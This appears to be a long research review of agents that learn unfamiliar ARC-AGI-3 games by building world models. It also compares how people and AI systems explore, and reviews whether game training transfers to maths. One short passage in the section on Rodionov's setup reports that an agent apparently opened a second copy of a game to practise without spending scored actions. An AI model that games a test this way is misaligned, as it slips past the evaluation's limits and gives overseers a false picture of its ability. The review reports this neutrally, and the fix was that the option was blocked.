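In an invented game, a row of seven cells has a yellow square in cell 1, a white square in cell 3, a red square in cell 5 and a green square in cell 7. The player has a left key and a right key. The agent presses right, and the white square moves to cell 4. It presses right again, and nothing happens. The agent encodes each frame as the positions of the four squares and writes this program:

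```python
def predict(state, key):
    new = dict(state)
    target = state["white"] + (1 if key == "right" else -1)
    if 1 <= target <= 7 and target != state["red"]:
        new["white"] = target
    return new
```

The program reproduces both moves. The agent guesses that the level ends when white reaches green. It searches for a route by applying each key to the current state, then to every resulting state, and so on. In this search, white reaches only cells 1 to 4. If the level has a solution, either the guess about the goal is wrong or the program lacks a rule.

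The agent has not yet touched the yellow square, so it goes there to see what happens. It predicts that white will move to cells 3, 2 and 1 while red stays in cell 5. On the third press, white arrives in cell 1 as predicted, but the red square disappears.

Several repairs would fit all five moves so far. Red might disappear on the fifth move, or when white enters cell 1, or when white touches yellow. The rule about yellow is the most useful guess, because it would still work in a later level where the yellow square is somewhere else. The agent adds two lines before the last one:

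```python
    if new["white"] == new["yellow"]:
        new["red"] = None
```

The agent replays the five moves through the new program, and all the predictions match. It searches again and finds a plan to press right six times. It carries out the plan, checks each frame against its prediction, and finishes the level when white reaches green. It has taken 11 actions, while a player who knew the rules from the start would have taken eight.

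Replaying the record tests whether

$$\hat F(\hat x_i, a_i) = \hat x_{i+1}\quad\text{for every recorded move } i,$$

where $\hat x_i$ is the encoded state and $\hat F$ is the agent's program. A program that passes can still be wrong about new situations. A table of the five recorded moves would pass too, and it would predict nothing else. Rodionov therefore also has the agent simplify its code by replacing special cases with shared rules.

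Rodionov's replay check requires the predicted frame to match the real one in all 4,096 cells once any animation has finished. A mismatch in one corner may reveal a clue the agent overlooked, but it may also lead the agent to waste effort modeling a decoration.

An agent with a computer may find an easier way to get a perfect simulator. In early versions of Rodionov's setup, the agent could identify the game it was playing, search the web, or open a second copy and practise there without using up scored actions. It apparently opened a second copy in one case. Rodionov blocked these options before the later experiments.

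### Looking for missing kinds of rule

In the seven-cell game, the agent had only one obvious thing left to test. A real game may have dozens of objects, and most experiments on them would waste actions. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that looks for signs that its list of object types, properties and rules is incomplete, and explores where it finds them.

A failed plan can expose an error in an agent's model, but the agent can plan only with mechanisms the model already includes. In the seven-cell game, the agent could not have planned to use the yellow square to remove the red one before it knew that this was possible.

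OPINE-World therefore keeps a tally of results beside its program. The tally groups them by type of object, action and context. In a deterministic game, if the same action on the same type of object has different results in what seems to be the same context, the description of the context must be leaving something out. Suppose the agent has clicked a lever 12 times, and a gate opened six times and stayed shut six times. The system looks for a property that separates the two outcomes, such as whether the player's figure was standing next to the lever. It then gives each group a priority for further exploration:

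$$\text{priority} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of times the most common result occurred}}{1 + \text{number of tries}}.$$

An action that the agent has never tried gets a priority of 1, and one that it has tried once gets 0.5. The lever's mixed results give it a priority of 1 − 6/13, or 0.54. If the figure's position explains those results, the agent can split them into two groups of six identical results, each with a priority of 0.14, and turn to something else. This reasoning wouldn't work in the many AutumnBench environments that involve chance, because a lever's results there might vary at random.

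The system also keeps notes in ordinary language for guesses too vague to program, such as that a colour may matter somehow. In a test on five games, it needed more actions and more rewriting per level without these notes.

On the public games, OPINE-World scored 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5. Courtis and colleagues compare the 78.4% with 1.5% for Opus 4.8 alone, but the lower figure is the model's official score on the semi-private games, so the comparison seems to mix two sets. Removing the tally is a fairer test because it uses the same games. Without the tally, the score with Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%, and the system finished 12 games instead of 20. In G50T, the full system completed seven levels, while the version without the tally kept repeating similar moves and completed none.

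Courtis and colleagues think the weaker version's problem was a lack of evidence, not poor modelling. In the nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels, the weaker version discovered 449 distinct effects and the full system 920, yet both versions' programs captured at least 96% of the effects they had seen. These totals overstate the difference in exploration, because an agent that gets further also meets more new objects. The full system discovered about 15 effects per completed level, and the weaker version about 17. The weaker version did repeat earlier action sequences more than twice as often (14.4% versus 6.0%), but an agent that is stuck for some other reason might do that too.

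Random exploration was a poor substitute for the tally. Courtis and colleagues found that a version that sometimes acted on random objects gathered little useful evidence and often disrupted plans that would have worked.

OPINE-World was also tested outside ARC-AGI-3 against WorldCoder, an older system that writes world models as code but needs a ready-made description of the objects. Both systems received that description. On a small puzzle with a key and a locked door, OPINE-World's first attempt took 6% more actions than the best possible plan, and WorldCoder's took 145% more.

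### Schema, DreamTeam and NOOA

Schema, the harness by Zeng and colleagues, follows the same loop but places more emphasis on encoding the frame. In the seven-cell game, an agent that had treated the yellow square as background could not have written the correct rule. Schema therefore treats the choice of objects and properties as a hypothesis that the agent may have to revise along with the rules.

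Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores include second attempts. When Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played it again and the higher score counted. Sol made its second attempts at a higher reasoning effort. Replaying low-scoring games and keeping the higher score raises the average even if the second player is no better than the first. For example, an agent that scores 60 or 90 with equal probability on each game averages 75 in single runs, but 82.5 if it replays every game it scored 60 on and keeps the higher score.

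DreamTeam, from NVIDIA, divides the work among six specialised agents that share one executable world model. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single agent can do the same job. Its system, NVIDIA Object-Oriented Agents (NOOA), is DreamTeam's successor and replaces 1,821 lines of role descriptions with 50 lines of instructions. NOOA writes one function to reduce a frame to the few variables that drive the game and another to predict how those variables change. It must also state what it expects to happen each time it submits a batch of actions.

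NOOA saved runnable model code in 22 of the 25 public games. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 85.1% and finished 170 of the 183 levels with a two-hour limit per game. Sol alone scored 13.3% on the same games in ARC Prize's test. Furgale and colleagues call the comparison "indicative" because the two tests allowed different budgets.

Courtis and colleagues list scores for several of these systems on the public games, all with GPT-5.5:

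| System | Approach | Score | Levels finished (of 183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPINE-World | Program, notes and a tally that guides exploration | 84.3% | 176 |
| baseline1 | Program that has to reproduce past frames | 63.7% | 146 |
| NOOA | One agent with a program and long-term memory | 50.2% | 118 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents with a shared program | 38.1% | 98 |

The systems had different limits on time and actions, so the table is only a rough guide to which design is best. For example, NOOA's two-hour limit may have kept it from completing some levels. All four systems use an executable world model, so the table also can't show how much such a model helps.

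### How much the program contributes

Rodionov's follow-up study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tests this directly. It compares four versions of one agent on the public games. The simplest version only has to describe the rules in a text file. The others add one requirement at a time: write the rules as a program, simplify the program regularly, and check it by replaying past moves. The scores, in per cent, were:

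| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With simplification and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring agents to write a program helped in only one of the four settings, and with GPT-5.5 at high effort it lowered the score by almost eight points. The version with all the requirements always scored highest, but it used about two to three times as many resources as the text version. Using a better model or higher reasoning effort often made more difference than any of the requirements.

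Each version played each game only once per setting, so some of the differences between versions are too small to mean much. In the game R11L, for example, the version with checks scored 100% with GPT-5.4 but 4.8% with the stronger GPT-5.5 at extra high effort. A drop that large in one game lowers a 25-game average by nearly four points, which is more than the gap between the text version and the version with checks in the GPT-5.5 setting.

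With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text version finished all 183 levels and scored 96.0%. The version with checks scored 98.8% but used more than three times as many resources. The text version took 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baselines, so an agent can play efficiently without maintaining a simulator. However, the model may have seen these games in training.

The agent could still keep a world model in its text file, and it could write short programs whenever it needed to calculate something. The study measures the value of requiring the world model to be a program, which seems modest for strong models.

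Furgale and colleagues ran a similar comparison with NOOA and GPT-5.5. The score was 50.2% with the world-model instructions and 41.7% with instructions to form and test hypotheses, a difference of 8.5 points. Replacing NOOA's long-term memory with plain text files lowered its score by 11.8 points, so memory contributed at least as much as the world-model instructions.

This also affects how to interpret Sol's rise from 13.3% to 85.1%. Sol reached 38.3% on the same games when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history, without asking it to write a world model. Strands Agents cites research in which an agent with a searchable log of its moves scored similarly to Schema with about a fifth as many tokens. Much of the benefit of a world-model harness may therefore come from giving the model reliable access to its earlier evidence.

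### Playing offline

Entrants in the 2026 ARC Prize competition could not use a frontier model over the internet. Their systems had nine hours on a single graphics processor to play a set of undisclosed games. For a set of 55 games, that is less than ten minutes of machine time per game, whereas the median game in Rodionov's follow-up study took more than four hours.

A harness depends heavily on the model inside it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that Prime Agent, which scores close to 100% on the public games with commercial models, scored between 0.00% and 0.27% in early competition entries that used open models. It kept resetting the games without finding a goal. The games were also different, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. The paper's own system, which focuses mainly on recognising objects in the grid, scored 16.53%.

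Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal. In June it had won an interim prize with The Duck, although its final entry may work differently. The Duck uses a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that explores each game by writing and running Python. It can view the board as an image or a grid of characters, and can use a tool to zoom in on one area. ARC Prize reports that hand-crafted tools made The Duck perform worse, and that its gains came from image input and better base models.

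The June runner-up, Reki, uses a model to choose actions based on pictures of the board. If clicks on one type of object never change anything, Reki stops clicking on that type for the rest of the level. StochasticGoose had to train a network to learn something similar.

Frieder's agent uses a larger Qwen model, with 176 billion parameters. To fit it on the available hardware, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The agent has no separately trained exploration policy. It keeps everything it learns about a particular game in its context and its files, which hold reusable scripts and notes on the rules. The submission that uses weights from reinforcement learning switches to them only after six hours.

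The agent scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, higher than Tufa Labs' winning score, but that leaderboard did not decide the prize. Frieder found no single component that explained the result and credits a combination of many choices in design, training and how the model runs.

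## How people and AI systems differ in learning a new game

Researchers can't tell from a high score what a player believed about a game. If an agent writes its world model as a program, they can read its beliefs in the code. For most players, they have to reconstruct those beliefs from what the player says, writes and does. ARC Prize has done this for several AI models, and Liu and colleagues have done it for people and AI systems playing the same games.

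### Three errors in the spring models

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, from May 2026, examines 160 runs on the public games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the default tests, so ARC Prize used extra runs in a mode that encouraged the model to describe its thinking. It may have played differently in those runs than in the scored ones.

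The most common error was learning what an action does without understanding how it fits into the game as a whole. In CD82, for example, Opus 4.7 failed to combine rotating and pouring. In CN04, it scored 0%. It had correctly worked out by step 23 that it could rotate a shape and then place it, but it tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was relying on meaningless signs of progress in the top row.

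The models also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and many other familiar games, and wasted actions testing rules from those games. GPT-5.5 took LS20 for the arcade game Breakout. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize had described the same problem in Push to Talk's interview *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He said that a model decides it is playing Battleships or Pac-Man and can't abandon the idea.

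While playing LS20, GPT-5.5 reasoned that the game "could be more like 'Breakout,' with bricks at the top and a paddle". This reads like one guess among several, although The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which quotes it, calls it a baseless assumption that ruined the run. A tentative guess would fit ARC Prize's comparison, in which Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In AR25, a game with mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 named the mirror effect but then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

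Finally, a model could win a level without learning the game. Opus's lucky win in KA59 is the clearest example. Opus failed differently in AR25. It understood the mirrored movement by step 4 and won the first level. At step 227, in the second level, it discovered that the mirror's axis could move, but it then lost track of this correct rule and turned to imaginary ones about punching holes.

Poor memory could explain some of this. If the harness discarded the models' hidden reasoning after every move, as it later did with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that dropped a correct rule may have done so because it no longer had the reasoning behind it. The runs are good evidence that neither model, as tested, had a usable world model of these games, but weaker evidence that they couldn't form one.

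### GPT-6 Astra's shorthand

By September, ARC Prize instead described how GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and developed its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves.

Invented notes for BP35 in this style might read "click(green) → gone" and "grav=up & above=clear → rise". From these two lines, a player can work out that clicking the support overhead will make the figure rise and that clicking a distant one won't. The player can also plan a click and a step together, which is the kind of combination Opus missed in CD82. The notes' short length also helps in the Standard harness.

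A model can write a false rule in neat notation, so the notes alone don't establish that Astra understood the games. Its play makes the notes more credible, because it would be hard to use fewer actions than the median person on almost every level while working from wrong rules. Together, the notes and the play are the best evidence so far that a system with a very high score achieved it by forming a world model, though they don't show whether Astra's model resembles a person's.

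### Recording people and AI systems on the same games

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues released a think-aloud study that directly compares how people and AI systems learn a new game. ARC Prize had already released records of people's moves, but those don't include the reasons for them. Liu and colleagues recruited paid participants online and asked them to say everything that went through their minds as they played. To enter the study, participants had to finish a practice game within ten minutes while thinking aloud. They then had up to an hour for each of three games. The instructions said that a detailed explanation mattered more than speed, and a reminder appeared after about ten seconds of silence.

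The dataset has 144 runs by 64 people across the 25 public games, with 136,876 actions matched to speech. The researchers added 250 AI runs published by others, one per game for each of ten configurations. Four configurations had no specialised harness: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of effort, and Astra in the Standard harness. The other six were Astra with the Provider Adapter, OPINE-World, two versions of Schema and two of VISTA, a harness that stores what the model has seen so the model can look it up later. Most comparisons with people use the 119 games that VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World finished.

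All 144 human runs were also successful, so the study compares only successful runs. The data exclude anyone who clung to a false theory and gave up, and anyone who failed the practice game. The models in ARC Prize's May analysis nearly always failed, so comparing them with these people would not show that people revise their beliefs and models don't.

Two of the researchers read the games' source code and agreed on the catalogue of 354 mechanisms. GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote code to detect when each mechanism first took effect in a run. It also read the transcripts and records to judge when each player first recognised a mechanism, and classified the purpose of each stretch of play. In the samples that people checked, 30 of 30 trigger labels, 97 of 100 recognition labels and 30 of 30 purpose labels were correct.

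Those are good results from small samples. If one label in 20 were wrong, a sample of 30 would still contain no mistakes about a fifth of the time. The samples are also too small to show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was as accurate with people's half-finished spoken sentences as with the written records of AI systems, some of which were its own.

### Expectations and analogies

Players recognised a few mechanisms before triggering them (4.0% for people, 7.3% to 11.3% for the VISTA, Schema and OPINE-World configurations), which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of prior knowledge. The AI systems' higher figures could mean that they know more about games in general, but these games are public, and some of the models may have been trained on them. Models also write down guesses that a person might not bother to say aloud, which could also contribute to the difference. Liu and colleagues caution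 that early recognition doesn't prove memorisation, because a player can infer a rule from the opening picture or from an earlier level.

People and AI systems drew analogies to things outside the game about equally often, in 37 of the 144 human runs (25.7%) and 26 of the 119 AI runs (21.8%). The difference could easily be due to chance. One VISTA agent compared LF52 to peg solitaire. A Schema agent used Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing one light also switches its neighbours, to interpret FT09.

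This changes how to interpret the May finding, because comparing an unfamiliar game to a known one is normal for people and for AI systems that win. The comparison does harm when the player keeps it after the game has contradicted it. The BP35 player who expected a Mario-style pipe dropped the idea in time. How often people fail to drop such a comparison is unknown, because those who failed badly enough would not be in the dataset.

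### Rough and exact descriptions

People and AI systems differ most clearly in how precisely they describe a rule. Liu and colleagues call a description qualitative if it explains how a mechanism works but omits some of its conditions, timing or amounts. Such descriptions appear in 72 of 144 human runs (50.0%) and 17 of 119 AI runs (14.3%).

One person playing G50T said at first that a grey clone was following them, but had not worked out how the clone's replay depended on the player's successful moves. In the same game, Schema, running a GPT model, recorded a downward movement as six pixels. In TU93, OPINE-World gave an enemy's patrol route as rows 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40, with a round trip of eight valid moves.

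If the enemy starts at row 16 and heads for row 40, a player who knows its exact route can calculate that after 50 moves it will have completed six round trips and be at row 28. A player who knows only that it goes back and forth has to keep watching. But this rougher description also fits a later level with a longer corridor, where the exact list of rows would be wrong.

The records could exaggerate this difference. Models usually receive the screen as numbers, so they can easily write down exact positions, while people see a picture. Schema and OPINE-World also have to express their rules in code, which requires exact numbers where a speaker could say "a bit further down". People may also know more than they put into words while busy playing. The figures describe what each group reported, so they are only indirect evidence about the form of its world models.

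Astra's runs show how misleading the reports can be. In the Standard harness, it finished 12 of the 25 games, and its visible records showed that it had recognised 77.5% of the mechanisms it could have observed. With the Provider Adapter, it finished all 25, but its visible records showed that it had recognised only 41.2%. Astra surely understood the games at least as well when it finished more of them, so more of its thinking was probably hidden.

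### How they explored

People and AI systems split their actions between learning and winning in similar proportions. Of people's actions, 47.2% only pursued a goal, 9.1% only gathered information and 28.4% did both. In successful AI runs, the figures were 57.1%, 11.9% and 30.5%. The gap in goal pursuit arises mostly because these categories cover 84.7% of people's actions but 99.5% of the AI systems'. Among the actions covered, goal pursuit alone accounts for 56% of people's and 57% of the AI systems'.

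An action can serve both purposes. One CN04 player tried to connect two shapes while saying that they would see what happened, so they could learn which connections work even from a failed attempt.

People were more willing than the AI systems to try something without a theory. When purple objects appeared in LF52, one participant said they didn't know what these were, clicked on them, and then tried jumping another object across them. Such exploration made up 40.6% of people's information-seeking actions and 10.7% of the AI systems'. Tests of a specific hypothesis made up 49% of these actions in both groups. In SC25, for example, a participant guessed that a yellow pattern caused teleportation, drew it, and checked where the character ended up. When the character later arrived somewhere unexpected, the participant tried other patterns and began to suspect that the character's size mattered.

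The gap between people and AI systems in exploration without a hypothesis is less certain than it looks, because the annotators put 35.5% of the AI systems' information-seeking actions in a mixed category, compared with 0.1% of people's. If all the mixed actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, the AI systems' total would be 46.2%, higher than people's. The true total could be anywhere from the reported figure to 46.2%.

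People also triggered 98.4% of the main mechanisms on the levels they reached, while the ten AI configurations triggered between 87.4% and 95.3%. However, the human figure includes only people who finished, and finishing usually means triggering nearly all the mechanisms. AutumnBench found a larger gap in the same direction, and also found that people used resets more systematically than AI systems did.

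The AI systems needed less evidence, or at least reported their conclusions sooner. On average, people first showed that they recognised a mechanism 90.8 actions after triggering it, compared with 24.4 actions for AI systems with harnesses. Some of the human delay probably came from putting thoughts into words, since people can press several keys before they speak and these participants had been told not to worry about speed.

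### Mistakes and corrections

The study counts several kinds of trouble in the completed runs:

| | People (144 runs) | AI systems (119 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about a rule | 15, of which 11 corrected | 593, of which 451 corrected |
| Failed attempt at a goal or subgoal | 1,002, with 916 recoveries | 822, with 728 recoveries |
| Input different from the one intended | 136, of which 134 corrected | 7, of which 6 corrected |
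| Admits not understanding a rule and offers no explanation | 79 | 29 |
| Goal of the level undetermined | 57 | 83 |

The AI systems had about five recorded false beliefs per run, while people had one in every ten runs. The real difference is probably smaller, because a false belief counts only if the player has accepted it, and people say much less about what they have concluded. An AI system's code and notes are full of definite statements that an annotator can check against the source. One CN04 player did say that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, but withdrew this explanation after finding that clicking its white endpoint was enough.

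Failed attempts are relatively easy to observe, and people and AI systems each made about seven per run. In a typical case from LP85, a participant planned to place an orange object first and a yellow one second, but moving the yellow one also moved the orange one, so the participant had to plan for both together. People recovered from 91% of their failed attempts and AI systems from 89%. These rates would be lower if the data included players who gave up.

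When the AI systems didn't know the goal, they had possible goals in mind on 79 of 83 occasions, compared with 36 of 57 for people. For example, a Schema agent in AR25 noted that the goal was unknown and considered both aligning a shape with a target and fitting it into a template. This matches the exploration data, in which people were recorded acting without a theory more often than the AI systems were.

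The study also gives some support to the idea that memory problems caused the errors ARC Prize saw in May. In the Standard harness, Astra later drifted away from 55 of the 221 main mechanisms it had recognised, or 25%. The rate was 3% (4 of 132) with the Provider Adapter and about 4% in the Schema and OPINE-World runs. The Adapter's records show less of Astra's thinking, so some drift may have gone unseen, but the Schema and OPINE-World records are fairly complete and show similarly low rates.

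### What a harder test would need

Good harnesses now finish nearly all the public games, and Liu and colleagues use their findings to propose harder ones. Since people and AI systems both anticipate some rules and use analogies, one proposal is to make rules that defy expectations. They point to Mars, an environment that changes the terrain, how characters behave and the order in which tasks depend on each other, so that common sense gives wrong answers.

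Games that reverse expectations would still have to be learnable for people, who rely on the same common sense. A designer who always reversed expectations would also become predictable. Liu and colleagues' other suggestion, emergent mechanisms, avoids this. The designer specifies only how neighbouring parts affect each other, and the useful effects come from combinations that the player has to discover. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the rules cover only when a single cell lives or dies, yet certain patterns travel across the grid. A test would need local rules that are absent from the models' training data.

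A second proposal is to make evidence accumulate slowly. Many ARC-AGI-3 mechanisms have an immediate and visible effect, so one good experiment can settle a question. Liu and colleagues recommend hidden states and chance, as in AutumnBench, and delayed effects. Suppose a lever opens a gate either 50% or 70% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, a player who starts out undecided needs nearly 40 pulls on average before the evidence favours 70% by 20 to 1. The player has to keep an accurate count throughout and decide whether the answer is worth that many pulls.

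The third proposal is a world too large to model exactly, in line with Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis. A player would have to decide which details matter for the current goal and leave out the rest, as people's rough descriptions do. AI systems may also be good at this. They wrote exact rules for games where such rules were available and useful, and Astra's shorthand already leaves out most of the screen.

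Liu and colleagues would also like tasks that require longer plans. After recognising all the relevant rules, people took another 95.1 actions on average to finish a level, and AI systems with harnesses took 49.2. These averages cover only the minority of levels where the records show that the player recognised every main rule (for people, 228 of 1,057 completed levels). As an example of a harder task, the researchers suggest building a device that sorts and transports objects. The player would have to work out which parts the device needs, build them, and test whether they work together.

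### ARC-AGI-4 and the invention gap

Around the launch of ARC-AGI-3, Chollet said that work on ARC-AGI-4 and ARC-AGI-5 was under way and that a new benchmark would appear every year. Sherwood News' *The toughest AI benchmark just got a whole lot tougher* quotes him naming continual learning, open-endedness and autonomous invention as topics for future versions. According to Faisal, ARC Prize now aims to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It targets the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas, not only known ones.

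ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* describes the remaining gap similarly, saying that AI can automate many valuable tasks but only people are capable of open-ended innovation. Mathematical work in 2026 makes that claim harder to defend. Faisal reports that ARC Prize itself cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude as a sign that AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has formalised them. Such a proof presumably needed some new ideas. If there is still a gap in invention, it may have more to do with choosing which problem to pose and how to formulate it.

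ARC-AGI-3 tests little of this, because its designers fixed every rule and goal. A test of invention also needs a way to score solutions its designers never thought of. The sorting device is a modest example of how that could work, since a program can check whether the objects end up in the right places however the player built the device.

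## Whether skill carries over between interactive and static tasks

If learning unfamiliar games is central to general intelligence, a system that gets better at it should also get better at other kinds of problems. Static tasks, such as mathematics questions and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, are a convenient way to check this because many such tests already exist.

Transfer means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Researchers can show it directly by training a model on games and measuring its maths score before and after. High scores on both games and maths are much weaker evidence, since newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. A method that works on both kinds of task also doesn't show transfer. For example, writing code and checking it against the evidence can help with both games and static puzzles, even if no model has learned anything from either.

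### Training on games and testing on maths

*Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a language model that can read images, on two simple games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10×10 board, and the model names the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, the model sees two pictures of an object and says whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned 0.1. The training included no maths problems, but the model's average on three visual maths tests rose from 47.7% to 50.6%. It gained more on geometry (44.8% to 57.1%) and on counting and arithmetic in scenes of 3D objects (54.9% to 81.7%).

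These games are barely interactive. Rotation is a static task with two possible answers. The Snake positions came from matches played by a separate small network, so the model's choice apparently had no effect on what it saw next. The prompt also explained the rules and the goal, so the model had nothing to explore.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to play three multi-turn games against itself: noughts and crosses, a three-card form of poker and a trading game. The only reward was for the final result. The model's average score on eight tests of maths, science and general knowledge rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. When the same model was instead trained to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model, it reached 39.7%, so imitation alone produced more than half of the gain.

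The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the official SPIRAL code on the same base model. Their average on the same eight tests rose from 33.1% to 37.5%, a gain of 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 in *SPIRAL*. About half of the smaller gain came from one test, Minerva Math, and the score on one competition fell from 50% to 45%. The two teams measured some scores differently, which may explain part of the gap. *SPIRAL* averages 32 attempts per problem on three small competition sets, while Feng and colleagues' scores on these sets correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, as they would with a single attempt per problem.

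Feng and colleagues also tried to make the games teach more general reasoning. Their method changes the training signal to

$$A_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{game}}\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi .$$

$A_{\text{game}}$ is how much better a game went than usual. GPT-4 reads the model's reasoning and assigns the other two values. $\varphi$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for abstract reasoning, and $\psi$ runs from −1 to 1 and is higher if the reasoning develops over the game. A win counts in full if the model compared expected values, but counts for little if it relied on "King beats Queen". Losses are weighted the same way, so the method also discourages abstract reasoning most strongly when it fails. The average rose to 43.3%, but the smaller model was now being trained on a stronger model's judgments of its reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to the games alone.

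*lmgame-Bench* (2025) reports a more mixed result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a 6×6 board. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, barely changed (89.5% to 89.0%), and its score on a database coding test fell from 25.0% to 17.5%. On Blocksworld, which involves planning how to rearrange blocks, its score rose from 9.0% to 29.5% when the blocks appeared in a two-dimensional layout but stayed at about 64% when the problem was in words. Better planning should have helped with both formats, so the model may mainly have learned to read positions from a grid.

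Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) report a result compatible with this in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*. When they trained models on conversational games, training on games about space and exploration transferred best to other games.

Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these experiments in *GlyphBench*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 games that show the board as a grid of text symbols. After training, its accuracy on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that each need a single answer, rose from 56.0% to 63.5%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, its score on ARC-style grid puzzles rose from 38.2% to 52.9%. This is the most direct evidence that practice with interactive grid games can help with static grid tasks. Scores on maths competitions barely changed (78.6% to 78.4%), and the changes on two software-repair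 tests were too small to interpret.

### Which models improve

The maths results depend heavily on what kind of model the researchers started with. A base model has learned only to continue text, while most public models have had further training in following instructions and answering questions. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), which trains a base model on game moves that a search program has ranked, fits the same pattern:

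| Study | Model | Further training before the games | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* | Qwen3-4B-Base | No | Six maths tests | 24.1% | 36.6% |
| *SPIRAL* | Qwen3-4B-Base | No | Eight mixed tests | 34.0% | 44.5% |
| Feng and colleagues (SPIRAL code) | Qwen3-4B-Base | No | Same eight tests | 33.1% | 37.5% |
| *SPIRAL* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Yes | Same eight tests | 23.9% | 25.9% |
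| *SPIRAL* | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | Same eight tests | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | Three maths tests with pictures | 47.7% | 50.6% |
| *lmgame-Bench* (Sokoban) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | School maths | 89.5% | 89.0% |
| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | Yes | Maths competitions | 78.6% | 78.4% |

The base models gained between 4 and 13 points, and the others gained 3 at most. The Llama model started lower than most of the base models, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference. The main exception is the 12-point gain in geometry that Xie and colleagues report.

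### Answer format

One explanation is that training on games teaches a base model to answer in the required format. The prompts that Feng and colleagues print for both the games and the maths problems include instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. A base model may solve a problem but get no credit because it leaves out the box. Feng and colleagues report that their base model failed to follow the required format during a trading game.

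Learning to format answers could raise scores substantially. Suppose a model reasons correctly on 45% of problems but boxes its answer only three quarters of the time, so it scores about 34%. If games teach it to box its answer 99% of the time, it will score nearly 45% without reasoning any better. That hypothetical gain is the same size as SPIRAL's main result. The real gain probably has several causes, but the averages alone don't show how much each contributed.

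Format may also distort comparisons between models. Xie and colleagues report that their game-trained model beats one trained on maths by 28.7 points in geometry. Most of that lead comes from one of the two geometry tests, on which the maths-trained model scored 3.8%, down from 45.6% before that training. It did well on the other test, so it could probably still do geometry. The scoring software may have been unable to read many of its answers.

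### Training on random rewards

Training can also improve a model's score when the rewards can't teach it which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) credits Shao and colleagues with first showing this in 2025, using Qwen2.5-Math. The model improved substantially when each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whether it was right or wrong, and also when only wrong answers earned a reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also uses the random-reward test.

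Researchers disagree about the reason. *Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes it to contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* argues that the training activates shortcuts to answers the model has memorised. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that random rewards mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. If any of these explanations is right, game training might bring out an ability that almost any training would bring out. This concern is more serious because almost all the game studies use Qwen models, though an effect in a maths-specialised Qwen may not occur in other Qwen models.

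As a control, Xie and colleagues repeated the Snake training with random moves labelled as the best and worst. The model then averaged 49.4% across maths, geometry and 3D scenes, compared with 49.1% before any training and 62.3% with correct labels, so something about choosing good moves in Snake did help. The model trained on random labels could still earn the reward for format, so the result is also evidence against format practice as the main cause of the improvement.

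The training helped much less with maths. The Snake training prompts included hints written by GPT-4o, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple. Training on Snake alone raised the maths average from 47.7% to 49.4% with these hints, but only to 48.0% without them, so most of this small gain depended on practising mathematical hints rather than on the game itself.

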